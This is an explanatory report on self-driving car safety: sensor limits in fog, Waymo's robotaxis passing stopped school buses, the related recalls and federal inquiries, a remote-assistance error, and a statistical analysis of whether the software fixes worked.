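The table shows that the camera and lidar get worse together. It doesn't show which is better, because a lidar can work with a very faint echo, while a camera needs contrast between the pedestrian and the background. Fog barely weakens car radar over these distances, because radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet.

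Recent tests show that fog can impair both lidar and cameras. In the experiments that Iqbal and colleagues reviewed in 2026, lidar missed most distant objects in heavy rain and dense fog. In the 2025 camera tests by Schmidt and colleagues, fog badly impaired one network but hardly affected another, so better training or network design can recover part of the loss, as Tesla argues. However, the fog in the camera tests was artificial, and none of the tests measured Tesla's cameras.

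In the crashes where FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead, radar could have measured that vehicle's distance and speed if it was moving. If it was stationary, an ordinary 2021 radar might have filtered it out, as it would a bridge or a sign, and only a high-resolution radar would have helped much. NHTSA did not specify in its summaries whether the vehicles were moving. Radar is less reliable at detecting pedestrians. If glare hid the pedestrian in the fatal crash, lidar would probably have been the better second sensor, since it supplies its own light and the air may have been clear.

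## Waymo and stopped school buses: a known failure that outlasted its fix

Waymo's driverless cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, but in 2025 some of them drove past school buses that had stopped for children. American school buses are large, with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side, so any of these sensors should detect one easily. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. None of the incidents is known to have involved a collision.

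### From the first videos to the recall query

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its whole left side. It passed close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after a media report of the incident. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had likely happened before.

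The school district in Austin, Texas, had better records because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused.

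| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users will do |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opened its first inquiry |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installed the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 cars |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opened its own investigation |
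| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars |

Five of the 19 Austin violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix because the cars involved may still have been running the old software. Waymo did not finish updating every car until 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

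That explanation does not fit the later incidents. A school official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* said that on 1 December, a Waymo car passed an Austin bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. On 19 December, another Waymo car drove through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. Waymo filed a recall between these two incidents, but it covered the fix that the cars already had, so they received no further update.

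Austin's count reached 24 by mid-January 2026, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets by 9 March. The NTSB added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Later news stories, such as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), still give lower figures of 19 for Austin and six for Atlanta.

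NHTSA uses a recall query to examine whether a remedy was adequate. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that its Waymo query covers about three-quarters of the cars the company owns. The agency has not concluded that the fix failed, and it has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March.

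### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. These features did not cause the fault until the 20 August release changed how the software predicts what others will do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. Presumably the software predicted that the bus was about to move.

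The update thus made a previously harmless feature dangerous. Waymo had changed the prediction step, which affected a decision about right of way. A test that measured only the average accuracy of the new predictions could easily have missed this problem.

After the fix, staying put for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm takes priority over getting out of the way. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, but Austin alone recorded 19 violations up to 14 November. At least seven of those violations therefore either had another cause or did not lead to a citation that Waymo linked to this fault. If some had another cause, the main change in the November update would not have removed it, although the update also included other improvements to how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

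### Detecting the bus, reading its signals and deciding to wait

To handle a stopped school bus, the software has to detect the bus, work out whether its signals require traffic to stop, and keep the car stopped until they no longer do. The videos clearly record the violations, as Koopman notes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, but they can't show which of these steps failed.

In the cases that investigators have described, the cars seem to have detected the bus. The Atlanta car stopped and then steered around it. The fault that led to Waymo's recall occurred in cars that were already stopping or had stopped for a bus. Austin's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that some cars did not stop at all. The software could have missed the bus in those cases, or detected it and misread its signals. Neither agency has published the data that would show which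 happened.

There is some evidence that the software has trouble reading the bus's signals. In an incident on 12 January 2026, the car stopped and its software sent a remote employee a query about whether the signals were active, so it had probably not determined this on its own. The angle of approach can also make signals hard to read. The stop arms are on the driver's side, so when a car comes from the right, as in Atlanta, the bus may block its cameras' view of them.

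The best-documented failure, the one that led to the recall, was in the decision to wait. The software had a reason to stop but then prioritized another goal. A gap in the training data could have contributed, because more recordings of buses waiting with their stop arms out might have improved the software's prediction, though more pictures of school buses would not have helped. Waymo's report does not describe the training data.

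School buses are common enough that Tech Brew gives Waymo's trouble with them as an example of a situation that doesn't count as an edge case. But encounters with them vary. The bus may be ahead, in the next lane, coming the other way or on a cross street. Its lights may be amber or red, and its arm may be folded, swinging out, extended or swinging back. The road may have two lanes, four lanes, a median or a turning lane. That makes 4 × 2 × 4 × 4, or 128 combinations, before counting other traffic and children. A few never occur, and some are probably hundreds of times more common than others.

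According to Blad, every state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus on a two-lane road without a median, but state laws differ for four-lane roads and roads with medians. The correct response to the same scene can therefore depend on the state. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo whether its software treats school buses differently from place to place, and how it detects and classifies a stopped bus.

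### Fallbacks in a car without a driver

A Level 4 car can stop safely by itself and can also use remote assistance, which SAE International defines as information or advice from a person elsewhere to a car that is driving itself. That person answers a question or suggests a route while the car's software keeps driving.

Both fallbacks appear in the NTSB's account of a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo says the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. The child had minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

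Eleven days earlier in Austin, remote assistance had made a safe situation dangerous. The NTSB reconstructs the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

1. At about 7:55 in the morning, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no median. It flashed its red lights and extended both stop arms.
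2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus from behind.
4. The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Novi the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane next to the Waymo car.
6. The agent answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

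The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. If the agent relied on the car's cameras, whatever made the signals hard for the software to read may have misled the agent too. That would be a common-cause failure, even though one of the two layers was human. Other possible explanations include haste, a poor video connection and an unclear screen.

If the agent wrongly answers "yes", the car waits longer than it needs to and holds up traffic, but a wrong "no" lets it drive past children who may be about to cross. A single "no" should not be enough to release the car. The software could require a second agent to agree, or ignore permission to go while the car's own cameras detect an extended stop arm. It could also follow a fixed rule to stay stopped until the bus has driven off or its signals have been off for several seconds. Under that rule, a bus that broke down with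 its lights flashing would block the car for a long time, but such cases are rare enough for people to check them more carefully.

Even a small error rate matters in a large fleet. If Waymo's cars met 3,000 school buses a week and sent a remote agent a question about one in 20, agents would answer 150 questions, and a 1 percent error rate would mean one or two wrong answers a week. In December 2025, a month before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo what role remote assistance plays and what criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote staff, according to School Bus Fleet.

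A car that wrongly calculates that it should clear the path for a bus may also drive on without contacting a remote agent.

Stopping is the right response to a school bus, but it can block an ambulance or cause a collision on a motorway. Driving on can be worse, for example when the road is flooded. In May 2026, Waymo filed a recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), because on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross. As with the school buses, the cars could detect the hazard and still make the wrong decision.

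### How developers repair a failure

After a failure like this, developers usually go through a loop of five steps:

1. **Collect.** Engineers gather recordings of the failure and of similar scenes. Most recordings are of no use for this. At the CES 2026 trade show, Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said that less than 1 percent of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew. Motional therefore built a machine-learning tool to find the useful part.
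2. **Label.** People or software mark where the bus is, what its lights and stop arm are doing, and when the car may go.
3. **Retrain.** Engineers train the network on the new examples, or change a rule if the fault lies there.
4. **Simulate.** They run the new software on the recorded scenes and on variations of them, and check that nothing else has become worse.
5. **Release.** They install the software on a few cars first and then on the rest.

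Waymo's first fix reached every affected car eight weeks after the first known case. The company's monitoring recorded that case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Engineers identified the fault in October, after such events had become more frequent. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule, and by 17 November every affected car had it. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

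In early December, Waymo also tested its cars with real buses. Hafezizadeh offered the district's car park, where Waymo spent four hours testing two cars with seven buses from different manufacturers. Two or three more violations happened after the test.

A short test like this can easily miss an occasional fault. If the software still failed in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the two cars drove up to a bus 200 times in those four hours, the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. A car park also lacks many of the difficulties of a street, such as oncoming traffic and other drivers who pass the bus illegally.

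Simulation has a related weakness: in a simple replay, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the new software does. If the car now waits where it previously drove on, the recording doesn't show how the driver behind would have reacted, so engineers would have to simulate that reaction.

If nearly all the collected cases involve oncoming buses, passing every one is good evidence that the car can handle those cases but weaker evidence that it can handle a bus on a cross street. The collection also depends on who was recording. Austin supplied many videos because every bus has a camera. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented violations by Waymo, which may mean there were none or nobody recorded them.

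### Measuring whether the fix worked

Austin's counts suggest that the fix helped but did not solve the problem. The school district recorded about 1.5 violations a week from 19 August to 14 November 2025, then issued six more tickets by 9 March 2026. Those six came over about 13 school weeks, or roughly one every two weeks, a drop of about 70 percent. The old rate would have produced about 19 or 20 violations in that time, and chance alone would very rarely reduce that to six.

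NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix is compatible with such an improvement, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose the fleet caused three incidents a week in the ten school weeks before the fix and one a week in the 36 school weeks after it. The fix would have cut the weekly rate by two-thirds, but 36 of the 66 incidents, or 55 percent, would still have come after it. A count without the number of weeks or encounters can show that a fix was incomplete, but not whether it reduced the rate of incidents. Because these cars pass children, the remaining incidents matter more than the percentage.

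The months since March look better. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the opening of the recall query. At one violation every two weeks, Austin would have recorded about ten, and the chance of recording none would be less than one in 10,000. If Waymo's statement is accurate and the district has kept ticketing as before, something has improved since the winter. By the 3/n bound, Austin's true rate could still be as high as about one violation every seven weeks. Waymo's claim also covers only citations, which require a camera or a witness and then a police decision, so it may leave out some incidents.

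The best measure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, counted separately for each software version. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has said publicly only that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 encounters ends in a violation would take 30,000 encounters without one. At an assumed 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten weeks, which is very fast by the standards of road safety statistics.

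Even a scene as familiar as a stopped school bus has a heavy tail of rare variants, and collecting enough evidence about any one of them is slow. If one combination of road, position and signals makes up one in 1,000 encounters, the fleet meets it three times a week. At that rate, the 300 encounters without a failure needed to show a failure rate below 1 percent would take almost two years, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

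Waymo also said that the November update made its cars better than human drivers around stopped school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers set a low standard, as school transport officials estimate that Americans illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that Waymo's cars committed 24 of the more than 7,000 violations Austin had recorded. These totals don't show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are more likely to pass a bus they meet, because Waymo's cars make up only a tiny share of Austin's traffic.

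Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, instead compared Waymo with other ticketed drivers. About 98 percent of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, whereas Waymo got two dozen. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, since a fleet meets far more buses than any single driver. But Waymo's cars run the same software, so a lesson from one violation can reach all of them, which is supposed to be an advantage of automated driving.

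### The recall over closed motorway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they might drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. The recall followed two groups of incidents, which Waymo describes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove from the adjacent lane between cones into a closed lane.

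As with the school buses, failures followed a first repair, in somewhat different circumstances. The causes also overlap. Waymo wrote that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Perception therefore played a larger part here than in the recalled school-bus fault, and missing training examples are a more plausible explanation, though Waymo's report does not mention any.

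The seven incidents on one day also show how failures cluster in a fleet. Seven cars with the same software can easily all make the same mistake in one day, which seven human drivers would rarely do, so the incidents are statistically closer to one failure than to seven.

The new software is meant to recognise construction zones better and to give them more weight against other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing is the most useful change for kinds of construction zone missing from the collected data, because the software does not have to be certain. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered a construction zone, which again depends on those staff making the right decisions.

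The two cases differed most in Waymo's immediate response. After the Bay Area incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and began to resume it only on 25 June, when it was already installing the new software. This in effect reduced the operational design domain (ODD), a safeguard that works even before engineers have found the cause. In Austin, Waymo kept its cars on the road during school hours while it repaired the software. It would have lost many rides by suspending service for the eight hours a day that the district requested, but it could have tried a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with scheduled bus stops at pick-up and drop-off times.
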